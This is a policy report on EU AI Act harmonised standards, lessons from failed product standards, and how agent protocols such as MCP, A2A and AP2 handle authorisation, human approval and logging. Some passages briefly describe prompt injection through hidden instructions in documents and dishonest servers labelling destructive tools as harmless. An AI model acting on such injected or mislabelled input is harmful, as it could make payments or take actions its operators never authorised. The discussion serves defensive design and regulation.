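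Even a general goal can rest on an assumption about the technology. Suppose a standard requires a competent person to review each irreversible action before the agent takes it. This is reasonable for an agent that sends 20 rejections a day. If an employer replaces that agent with a group of agents that handles 20,000 applications overnight, the requirement still applies, but no recruiter can carry it out properly. The original wording would not settle whether to limit the number of actions or accept another form of oversight, so the committee would have to decide.

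### When a cited standard falls behind

A late standard leaves companies uncertain, and one that has become outdated can still protect them legally. Suppose the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard in 2027 that requires tests against the known ways of hiding instructions in documents. In 2028 researchers find a new way that works on most agents. A provider that runs only the tests in the standard is still presumed to conform, and an authority that wants to challenge this has to show that the standard is deficient. A competitor that has replaced those tests with better ones has to prove its compliance without the presumption.

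The European Commission could restrict or withdraw the citation, but its own evaluation describes the system of formal objections as too long, cumbersome and inefficient. At the average pace, a revised standard would take more than four years from the start of drafting to citation, though a short amendment might take much less. Authorities can also act against a dangerous system that meets every standard, but they have to find the danger first.

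The October 2025 shortcut makes this risk more immediate. If JTC 21 publishes a text and leaves the enquiry comments for the next edition, the first edition may contain faults that experts have already pointed out. Once the Commission cites that edition, companies can rely on any faulty clauses until a corrected edition has gone through the same process.

JTC 21 could reduce the problem by keeping lasting duties in the standard and putting lists of attacks and test cases in a separate document that it updates often. This is legally difficult because the Commission cites a particular edition, here EN 18286:2026, after checking its text. If a new list of attacks changed what a provider had to do to earn the presumption, the Commission would need to check it too, and the delay would return. If the list stayed outside the citation, providers could ignore it without losing the presumption. In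 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes intended to speed up standard-setting, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but even a process twice as fast would take about three years on average, including the time to prepare the request.

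## Quality: whether meeting the standard makes a product safe

A standard can be delivered on time and still be bad. Its clauses may fall short of what the law requires, which the Commission tries to check before it cites the standard. Or they may satisfy the law on paper, but products that follow them still hurt people, which often becomes clear only after years of use.

### Checking a standard against the law

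ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request* sets out criteria shared by the standards bodies and the Commission. A committee checks its own draft against them, and the Commission's assessors then apply them again. Several criteria concern Annex Z, a table at the back of a harmonised standard that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they support.

CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025) records a training session for drafters of medical standards. One example was a draft that required manufacturers to supply "sufficient instructions" for reading a test indicator. The draft's Annex Z paired this clause with a legal rule that instructions must suit the training of the intended users and use terms they readily understand. The assessors decided that the clause did not cover the rule, because it gave no technical means of meeting the rule. A clause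 requiring the maker of an AI recruitment agent to provide "sufficient" human oversight would probably fail for the same reason.

The ban on arbitrary choices allows a standard to offer manufacturers options only if it gives an objective and reproducible criterion for choosing between them. The standard for swallowable camera capsules broke this rule by letting the manufacturer and the test laboratory agree on a substitute for the prescribed model of a human torso, so two laboratories could get different results for the same capsule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2191* (2022) cites the standard but denies the presumption of conformity to anyone who uses that option.

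A standard should regulate the product, not the company, and should not dictate whether the manufacturer, the customer or an independent laboratory tests it. Any duty to use an outside tester therefore has to come from the law.

None of the criteria requires evidence from accidents. The closest ones require drafters to consider all relevant risks and to justify any new edition that reduces risk less than the previous one. The second requirement does not apply to the first AI Act standards, because they have no earlier editions.

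### How often drafts fail

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation names "recurrent quality issues" in drafts as one of the root causes of delay. In machinery, assessors found drafts non-compliant in 198 of 243 assessments (about 81%) between March 2024 and March 2025, according to Intertek (2025), a testing company that quotes the assessors' activity report. Another 31 drafts passed outright, and 14 passed conditionally, a verdict that assessors reserve for problems with the dates of other standards on which the draft relies.

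For medical devices, CEN-CENELEC's slides break down 94 assessments since October 2023 by drafting stage.

| Stage | Compliant | Conditional | Non-compliant, limited changes needed | Non-compliant, redrafting needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | 6% | 6% | 59% | 29% |
| Public enquiry | 17% | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| Formal vote | 45% | 0% | 41% | 14% |
| Last confirmatory assessment | 33% | 6% | 61% | 0% |

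Only drafts that failed at the formal vote go on to the last assessment, so the lower pass rate there does not mean that drafts got worse. But after years of work, more than half failed at the formal vote.

A draft standard can fail its assessment without being unsafe. The most frequent fault in the medical drafts, at 43%, was an Annex Z that did not properly relate the standard's clauses to the law. Incomplete treatment of risks came fifth, at 19%. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, blames the checks that the Commission introduced after *James Elliott* for significant delays in *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024). The consumer group ANEC (2025) would also replace the present system, but with a permanent, independent body inside the Commission that has wider expertise, including in fundamental rights and accessibility.

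The medical figures partly support the industry's position, since many faults concern the link between the standard's text and the law. But that link determines which legal duties a manufacturer can presume it has met, so an error could excuse a company from proving something the standard never addressed.

### The checklist and the AI drafts

Officials used the same criteria when they reviewed the AI drafts in February 2025. Besides the problems with scope, structure and detail, the European Commission reported difficulties with how the standards fitted together. For example, a provider needs to know whether a risk it identifies under one standard determines what it must log under another.

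It is hard to decide how detailed a standard should be. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that a large number of abstract or open-ended requirements would be highly counterproductive. It also acknowledges that a standard covering every sector may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds or oversight measures for each system. It says the standards should instead specify how providers select those thresholds and measures and how they verify that they work.

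When a provider sets its own limit for wrongful rejections, the checklist still requires the standard to supply an objective criterion for that choice. There is a precedent in medical devices, where the risk management standard, EN ISO 14971, leaves manufacturers to define acceptable risk. The Commission cited that standard in 2022. But a heart valve manufacturer can base its limit on decades of clinical results, while the maker of a recruitment agent has little comparable evidence.

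The Commission also handles the AI drafts differently from most others. Its own staff attend the drafting meetings and later assess the finished text. The Commission argues that this lets them catch early the kind of fault that often led to rejections when it relied on outside consultants. Those consultants may explain a verdict but may not advise a committee on how to make its draft compliant. The AI arrangement is probably faster, but it gives up some independence because officials judge the work of a committee they have guided for years.

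### ISO/IEC 42001 and the problem of certifying a company

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly for its definition of risk and partly because it found that the standard's management system had a different overall objective from the one in Article 17. The Joint Research Centre makes a similar criticism of international AI standards in general. A company can therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and gain no presumption of conformity from it. The Commission compared texts rather than products, so its finding isn't evidence that certified companies sell worse agents.

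EN 18286, the standard that JTC 21 wrote instead, also regulates the company, as Article 17 does. Assessors judge a standard against the law it supports, and a standard that covered only product properties could not have supported Article 17. The Commission had already accepted a standard that regulates the company for medical devices when it cited EN ISO 13485, their quality management standard, in January 2022.

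This resolves the conflict with the checklist but limits what compliance proves. A provider that follows EN 18286 has procedures for testing its agent and acting on the results. A customer still has to find out how demanding the tests were and how well the agent did.

### EN 18031: a citation with conditions

The rules for radio equipment are a good guide to how the Commission might treat a flawed AI standard, because they also regulate software through a product law. In a regulation published in January 2022, the Commission activated requirements for connected devices, such as phones, smart toys and baby monitors, to protect networks, personal data and users' money.

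Manufacturers originally had until 1 August 2024 to meet these requirements. Under the radio equipment law, they could assess their own products against them only if they fully applied cited standards, and none existed. CEN and CENELEC asked for more time, and in 2023 the Commission postponed the requirements by a year. The two bodies published the three EN 18031 standards in August 2024. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) gave the standards legal effect on 30 January 2025, six months before the new deadline of 1 August 2025 (European Commission, *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*).

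The citation came with restrictions.

| Standard | Equipment | Where it gives no presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18031-1 | Connected to the internet | The user is allowed not to set and use a password |
| EN 18031-2 | Processes personal data, including toys, childcare products and wearables | The same; also where certain products, such as toys, do not ensure access control for parents or guardians |
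| EN 18031-3 | Handles money or virtual currency | The same; also the criteria for assessing secure updates |

The password restriction concerns two clauses that a manufacturer could apply while still letting the owner of a product, such as a camera, skip setting a password. The manufacturer keeps the presumption of conformity if the camera will not work until the owner sets one. If the owner can skip this step, a notified body has to verify the product, according to NIST (2025). The Commission left the text of the standard unchanged, but it gave manufacturers a strong financial reason to require a password.

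The restriction on updates is harder to avoid through product design. The Chinese research institute CAICT explains that the clause lists four ways of protecting an update, including digital signatures and access controls, and that none is enough on its own for a device that handles financial assets. The manufacturer of such a device has to show that its product goes beyond the standard.

The Commission closed a gap that attackers were known to exploit, which was weak passwords. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. The requirements have applied only since August 2025, so it is too early to tell whether attackers break into fewer of the devices that follow EN 18031.

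The Commission could restrict an AI standard in the same way. It might cite the standard on human oversight but deny the presumption of conformity to systems that let a customer switch off human approval for irreversible actions. The provider of a biometric system would have reason to leave out that switch, because it might otherwise need a notified body to assess the system. The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own system in either case, so it would lose only the presumption, and some providers might accept that to keep the switch.

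### Breast implants and hip replacements

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had a certified quality system but still filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined business records or had the implants inspected. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, some 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

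A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, reported in 2012 that these implants were two to six times as likely as other brands to rupture or leak. It added that chemical tests had found no sign that the gel posed a significant health risk.

A better standard would not have prevented this, because European standards for breast implants already existed and the company concealed what it was really using. The weakness was in the inspections. In *Schmitt* the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The EU's 2017 medical device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying that law and reducing its burden, alongside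 its *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

Some metal hip replacements wore in a way that the standard test of the time did not cover. That wear test simulated walking with the artificial socket at a favourable angle. Surgeons sometimes place the socket more steeply, and the metal ball can then grind against the socket's edge and shed debris into the surrounding tissue. The manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hip in August 2010, after registry data from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. ISO published a separate test for this kind of edge wear in 2018. Before then, a notified body could have checked the standard test results carefully and still missed the danger.

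### Comparing Europe with the United States

In a 2016 cohort study in the *BMJ*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues tried to measure how well the whole system works, which individual scandals do not show. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. They found alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

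After the researchers adjusted for factors such as device type and company size, devices approved first in the EU had a rate of alerts and recalls 2.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because only 73 devices had an alert or recall, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Its cause is less certain. Manufacturers chose where to apply first and may have taken their riskier designs to Europe. The group counted as "first in the EU" includes 103 devices that never gained American approval, while devices sold only in the United States are not in the sample. Alerts are also a poor measure of harm, since an alert may concern a misprinted label or a fatal defect.

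The study also did not compare devices that met technical standards with devices that did not. Manufacturers in the United States and Europe used many of the same international standards, and the approval systems differed more than the standards did. For most high-risk devices, the American regulator reviewed the evidence and expected proof that the device was effective, while in Europe a notified body paid by the manufacturer checked safety and performance. The results are therefore better evidence about who approves a device, and on what proof, than about the quality of standards. They also predate the 2017 law.

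### Chests of drawers that fell on children

The American standard for chests of drawers, first published in 2000 by the private standards body ASTM International, was inadequate because its main stability test was unrealistic. A tester opened one drawer of an empty chest and placed a 50-pound weight on that drawer. At home, the drawers are full of clothes, the chest may lean forward on a carpet, and a child may pull out several drawers and climb them.

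The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, counted nearly 200 children killed by falling clothing storage furniture between 2000 and early 2022. Its staff concluded that the ASTM standard did not adequately address these conditions, and in October 2022 the agency adopted a mandatory rule of its own. Two months later Congress passed the STURDY Act, which required a test that accounted for children weighing up to 60 pounds, loaded drawers, several open drawers, carpet and the force of climbing.

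Congress still left the measurements to ASTM. If a revised private standard met the conditions in the Act, the agency had to make it compulsory. ASTM published its revision in February 2023, and it became binding that September in place of the agency's rule.

The old standard does not explain every death, because compliance was voluntary. In 2016 IKEA recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States that, according to the regulator, did not meet even the ASTM test. But stricter compliance would not have fixed the faults in the test. Lawmakers specified what the test had to simulate only after 22 years and pressure from parents whose children had died. About two months later, ASTM published a standard that met their conditions, building on a revision it had already begun. This case gives some support to BEUC's call for more detailed product laws, but only for hazards that lawmakers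 can describe as concretely as a child on an open drawer.

### How boilers became safer

At the start of the twentieth century, hundreds of steam boilers exploded in the United States every year. In March 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed a law on boiler construction two years later. Other states had different rules or none, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a common code, with a first edition dated 1914.

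The code worked because engineers could calculate when a boiler would burst. Steam pressure stretches the shell, and the stress grows with the pressure and the radius and falls as the plate gets thicker. The riveted seam is weaker than solid plate. The code combined these facts in a formula for the highest permitted pressure:

P = (S × t × E) / (5 × R)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of solid plate, and R the inner radius. The 5 is a safety factor. Take a shell with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a seam 80% as strong. It should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the code's limit was a fifth of that, about 147. Before the boiler was used, an inspector watched as it was filled with water and pressurised to one and a half times the limit,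 about 220. Water is safer than steam for this test because it releases far less energy if the shell breaks.

The inspectors worked for states, cities or insurance companies. Insurers had to pay when a boiler they covered exploded, so they had a direct interest in strict inspections. Accidents and failed inspections also gave ASME evidence for revising the code. As steel and testing improved, ASME lowered the safety factor in stages from 5 to 3.5.

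Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even as boilers ran at higher pressures. Part of the decline had other causes. Welding replaced riveted seams, steel improved, and many factories switched from their own boilers to electric motors. Insurers had also begun inspecting boilers in the 1860s, long before the code. But the formula and the water test addressed the way boilers actually failed, so it is reasonable to think that they saved many lives.

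### Why some standards work better

Electrical safety standards for many household appliances require a tester to push a jointed metal probe into the openings. The probe imitates a finger and is 12 millimetres thick and 80 millimetres long. If it can touch a dangerous live part, the appliance fails. As with the boiler, the tester examines the product itself, and two competent laboratories should reach the same result.

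An independent tester is of little use without access to the product and a reason to look closely. TÜV Rheinland began in 1872 as an association for inspecting steam boilers. A boiler inspector could measure the plate and test the shell by filling it with water, but the auditors who visited PIP relied on the manufacturer's account of what was in its implants.

Boiler engineers also had time to learn from failures. ANEC notes that a pressure vessel can remain in service for 40 years or more, and that the pressure vessel industry cares more about having safe standards than getting them quickly. Engineers could apply lessons from one generation of boilers to the next because both burst for much the same reasons. Boiler accidents were also hard to overlook, whereas doctors needed a registry to see the pattern when hip implants wore out slowly inside patients.

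JTC 21 could write a strong standard for an agent's permissions, because testers can check whether the software around the agent blocks a forbidden action, just as they use the metal finger to check whether a live wire in an electrical appliance can be reached. A standard for the agent's judgement would be harder to write, because nobody can yet measure judgement as reliably as the thickness of a plate, and it may change with the next model.

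The feedback is weaker too. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But providers can only report breaches that someone notices, and neither a rejected applicant nor the employer can easily tell that a rejection was a mistake. Without records that can be compared across many employers, a standard that fails to prevent such mistakes could remain in use for years.

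## What agent protocols decide

A recruitment agent has to meet the AI Act's full high-risk requirements, but many other agents do not have to. One example is an online shop's customer-service agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Act's transparency duties apply to such an agent, and it becomes high-risk only if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Data protection law covers the customer's records, and consumer law determines when the shop owes a refund. Neither sets out in detail how the agent should connect to the payment system or when an employee should confirm a payment. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft supports requirements that apply only to high-risk systems. The most detailed rules on how this agent acts may therefore be those of MCP, the protocol that connects it to the shop's software.

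### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Protocol writers use words in capitals to show how binding a rule is. The usual definitions come from a 1997 memo by Scott Bradner for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's core protocols. MUST means that a rule is an absolute requirement, SHOULD means that a developer may depart from it for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY means that it is optional. A 2017 update added that the words have these meanings only when they are in capitals.

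Even MUST is weaker than a legal duty. Software that breaks such a rule does not conform to the protocol, but no authority will fine its developer. The practical effect depends on whether the software at the other end can detect the breach. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the current version of 28 July 2026, requires every request to state which version of MCP it uses and the server to reject any request that does not. A developer who forgets this will find out the first time the program runs. But a program that breaks a rule about whom to trust may work perfectly, so the breach may go unnoticed until someone inspects the program.

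The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) included among its safety principles "Users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". The "must" is in lower case rather than capitals, so the sentence is a principle and not a formal requirement. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the American intelligence agency, quotes an admission in MCP's documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

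The current version does contain a narrow, binding consent rule, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Servers that use one fixed identity to connect many clients to another company's service "MUST obtain user consent" for each client that registers automatically. The rule would not cover a shop whose server reaches only its own refund system.

### How the agent finds the refund tool

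Suppose a customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived broken. The application that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which sends requests. The shop runs an MCP server, which offers tools for tasks such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The client first requests the server's list of tools.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and a schema (a machine-readable definition of the inputs the tool accepts). The model uses the description to judge whether the tool fits the complaint. The protocol sets this format, while the shop or its software supplier writes the content.

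The schema can also limit what the agent does. The shop might define a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount up to €50. Servers MUST check all inputs, so a conforming server would reject a request for €500 regardless of the model's output. Servers MUST also limit how often clients can call a tool, but MCP leaves the figure to the shop. If the shop allowed 20 refunds an hour, a malfunctioning agent could pay out at most €1,000 in that time.

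A server can add hints, which MCP calls annotations, about whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether a client can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. The hint about repetition matters here because a second call might pay the customer twice. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that clients should assume the worst when a hint is missing. They also report that many servers provide no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

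A dishonest server could describe a destructive tool as harmless. The current version therefore has a binding rule that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". It leaves the application to decide which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients trust a server simply because someone installed it. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often change what it does later without new approval.

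### Who authorises the refund

MCP requires servers to have "proper access controls" but does not define "proper". It offers its own scheme for controlling access, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says "Authorization is **OPTIONAL**". The shop could use this scheme, build another, or rely on its internal network to keep strangers out.

If the shop adopts the scheme, much stricter rules apply. An authorisation server chosen by the shop gives the client a temporary access token. The client MUST name the server it wants the token for. The shop's refund server MUST reject any token issued for a different server, such as the one that runs the shop's newsletter, and MUST NOT pass the client's token on to the payment company.

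Each token also has scopes, which list the actions it permits. Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need. The agent might start with permission to read orders and ask for permission to pay refunds when it first tries to pay one. A client acting for a user SHOULD make that further request, while a client acting on its own behalf MAY make it or give up.

The shop decides which scopes exist and who receives them. In a large company, the person using the agent may never see this decision. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection once, after which employees inherit access through their groups.

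### Whether a person approves it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. There "**SHOULD** always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts, and clients SHOULD display a tool's inputs before sending them. MCP expressly lets developers design the interaction as they wish. An agent that pays refunds overnight without human approval can still conform if its developer has a good reason.

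This advice suits a programmer watching a coding agent better than it suits a shop. In a shop's chat, the user is the customer, who is unlikely to refuse their own refund. An employee would have a reason to refuse but is not in the conversation. Asking "the user" to confirm could therefore satisfy the wording without protecting the shop.

For a stronger check, the shop's server MAY answer the refund request by asking for more information, such as a supervisor's confirmation, and complete the payment only after a reply. If the client cannot handle such questions, the server has to return an error and the payment does not go through. But the reply comes from the client, and the standard message does not prove that a person wrote it. A shop that needed proof would have to make the supervisor log in separately.

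In many products, the customer's settings decide whether an agent needs approval to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's agent builder, which requires approval by default but lets the business change this for each action. Agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval.

MCP's maintainers have begun to account for agents that run unattended. A draft extension for transferring files, presented on the Model Context Protocol blog in November 2026, has the application ask the user before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent. According to the Model Context Protocol website, MCP's interest group on annotations still lists how annotations relate to human approval as an open question.

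### What the shop records

Under MCP, clients SHOULD "Log tool usage for audit purposes". MCP does not specify how long to keep these logs or require them to include the customer's message. It reserves optional fields for tracing, which can help the shop link the agent's request to later steps in its payment system.

The July version also began to phase out MCP's own logging feature. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) points developers to general tools such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. The old feature mainly carried diagnostic messages from servers to clients, so removing it does not abolish an audit requirement. Two months earlier, the NSA had reported that many implementations kept no logs or only minimal technical data, but it gave no count.

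The application's developer and the shop therefore make the choice. Bookkeeping rules normally require the shop to record the €40 payment, but not what the agent read before making it. Without a record of what the agent read, an accountant could confirm the payment but couldn't tell whether the agent had misunderstood the complaint.

### What the server knows about who is acting

Under the Model Context Protocol, a client SHOULD give its name and version with every request. The protocol does not verify these details, so it advises servers not to rely on them for security decisions.

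A token is better evidence because it shows that the authorisation server gave the caller access to the refund system, and the shop can tie it to an employee's or customer's account. If the shop gives the agent a single token of its own, all the agent's refunds will look alike to the server. The token also does not show which model chose to pay, whether a supervisor agreed, or whether the person in the chat bought the kettle. The shop can confirm the purchase by making customers log in and checking that the order belongs to their account.

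Identification is weaker still when agents use ordinary websites instead of MCP. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found that seven published stable identifiers that websites could check. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so a website could verify where they came from.

### Identity and authority in A2A and AP2

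Before paying, the shop's agent might ask a courier's agent whether the parcel was damaged in transit. A2A covers this kind of exchange. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.

A2A is stricter than MCP about checking the caller. According to the A2A Protocol website, its May 2025 version already included the rule that servers "MUST authenticate every incoming request", and AI Era's *A2A Protocol* quotes the same rule from version 1.0. But the agent's own card sets the requirements for that check, and the protocol does not cover how a caller obtains its credentials. The receiving company also decides what an authenticated caller may do. The courier might know that the request came from the shop but not whether the customer had agreed to share the delivery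 details.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans, internal reasoning or tools. This helps companies protect their systems, but a shop cannot use A2A alone to check how a courier's agent reached its answer.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, deals more directly with a customer's authority. It covers purchases, so it would apply if the customer asked a personal agent to buy a replacement kettle. In the original design, a customer who is present approves the exact goods and price by signing a "cart mandate" with a cryptographic key. A customer who will be away signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price.

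The seller can check the signature and compare the order with the conditions. If the customer set a limit of €60, the agent could not use that mandate to justify buying a €90 kettle. MCP can carry a price limit too, but a developer has to add it. AP2 gives different companies a common way to express the limit and prove who set it.

### Why companies follow rules that no law imposes

A shared protocol saves developers work. Without one, they would have to build up to 100 private connections to link ten shops with ten agents. The protocol reduces that to 20, one for each shop and each agent. Every company that joins also makes the protocol more useful to the rest.

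Agent protocols are used widely enough for what they decide to matter. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP at the end of 2025. Six supported A2A, all of them business platforms. More than 150 organisations backed A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to Linux Foundation figures from April 2026 cited in Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* Backing a protocol is easier than using it, so Staufer and colleagues' figures are better evidence of practice.

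The network also limits what one company can add alone. The shop could mark its refund tool with a private field that means "a supervisor must approve this". Clients it had programmed to recognise the field would wait for approval, but the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that off-the-shelf clients "won't read a key they've never heard of". To change how everyone's agents behave, the shop would have to persuade the maintainers to add the field to the common specification.

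Software kits extend this influence to developers who never read the specification. A kit supplies ready-made code for sending requests and checking replies, and MCP's maintainers report that client and server developers use their tools as a starting point. The kit's defaults become the defaults of many products. For example, developers using the official kit for the TypeScript programming language have to switch on the protocol's July 2026 version themselves, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, and their agents keep using older rules until they do.

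Leaving a protocol becomes harder as a company builds more connections with it, because the company would have to rewrite them and persuade its partners to do the same. Staying also takes work, because MCP now plans two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. A policy adopted in July gives developers at least twelve months before a feature they rely on is removed.

Large companies have more freedom. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors often promoted their own connectors over open MCP servers. Vendors also add controls that MCP does not guarantee. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that Google Cloud offers detailed permissions and audit logs for its MCP servers, and that GitHub lets organisations switch MCP access on or off.

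These pressures enforce the message format much better than the safety advice. A shop that sends malformed messages loses its connection at once, whereas one that removes human approval may process refunds faster and spend less on staff. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted environment. Business customers, by contrast, want more detailed warnings about tools.

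### What a protocol cannot do

Suppose the customer lied about the kettle being broken. The agent has a valid token, the amount is below €50, a supervisor clicks "approve" and the client logs the call. Everyone has followed MCP, but the shop has still paid a refund it did not owe. The protocol can carry the permission and the record, but it cannot ensure that the model or the supervisor judges the customer's story correctly.

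The opposite mistake, wrongly refusing a refund, is harder to see because the agent may never call the refund tool. MCP then has no call to authorise, confirm or log, so the shop would have to review the conversations to find out how often this happened.

Hints about tools do not make a model resist prompt injection. A well-designed application could ask for approval before any payment once the agent has read text from an untrusted source. The danger also depends on which tools the agent has in the same session, so a hint about one tool cannot show whether a combination is risky. For firm guarantees, the maintainers recommend controls such as sandboxing and network restrictions instead of hints.

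### How far developers and users follow the advice

According to the NSA, many implementations of MCP omit authentication, and those that include it often fail to separate permissions, such as permission to read a record and permission to delete it. In the shop, any program able to look up an order might also be able to pay a refund. The agency gives no figures for either problem. Because authorisation is optional, a server without a login does not in itself break MCP's rules.

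Users seem to rarely choose tighter limits. The maintainers reported in March 2026 that about 17% of users of GitHub's server had turned on its read-only mode. Many of the others may have needed to change files, so the figure does not show that they were careless.

### What developers disclose about their agents

A shop choosing an agent would also want to know how well it behaves. The AI Agent Index recorded what developers had made public about 30 prominent products by 31 December 2025.

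| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer refers to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| No safety framework documented | 10 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

A developer with a blank entry may still have done testing, because Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index also predates the AI Act's transparency duties, which began to apply in August 2026, so more developers may now disclose that their agents are AI.

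The gaps were widest for business platforms, the products a shop would be most likely to buy. Information was missing from 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Many platforms let customers build their own agents and make them responsible for the safeguards. The platform's developer then cannot foresee every use, and the shop cannot inspect the model. Four of the 30 products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. For most of the others, a shop could more easily find out whether the agent supported MCP than whether anyone had tested it for mistaken payments.

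## Who governs the consortia, and when their rules bind

Eight people could turn the advice on human approval in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) into a requirement, and the two who lead the project can veto any change. Half of the eight work for Anthropic, which created the protocol. Even if the advice became a requirement, a shop would have to follow it only if another company could exclude shops that did not.

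### The Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as a new home for MCP. The payments company Block also contributed an agent program called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

Companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation, which sets their rights by membership tier. The fees below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and other companies pay more.

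| Tier | Fee | Role in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can seek election to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people to committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Can take part, but has no vote or board seat |

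The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 its *Governing Board* page listed representatives of all of them except Block, and one from Shopify for the Gold members. There were 36 Gold members by February. The foundation had 305 members by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and the newest Associates included the American agency NIST.

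The Agentic AI Foundation's board sets strategy and has the final say on which projects the foundation hosts. A Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum company, reviews applications first. Under the foundation's admission rules, a project needs votes from more than half the committee, so five Platinum companies must support it. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for AWS, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that anyone can watch the committee's meetings.

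A2A now belongs to the same foundation. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, and IBM merged a similar protocol into it in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that A2A has since moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the AAIF. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed on 27 August 2026 that the AAIF had accepted it as a "Growth Stage" project. The same eight companies therefore hold most of the board seats at the foundation that hosts both main agent protocols.

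### Who can change MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, posts belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer. Maintainers look after particular areas, such as a software development kit. Core Maintainers decide on changes to the specification, and a Platinum fee does not buy a vote on those changes. Lead Maintainers, who are also Core Maintainers, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers.

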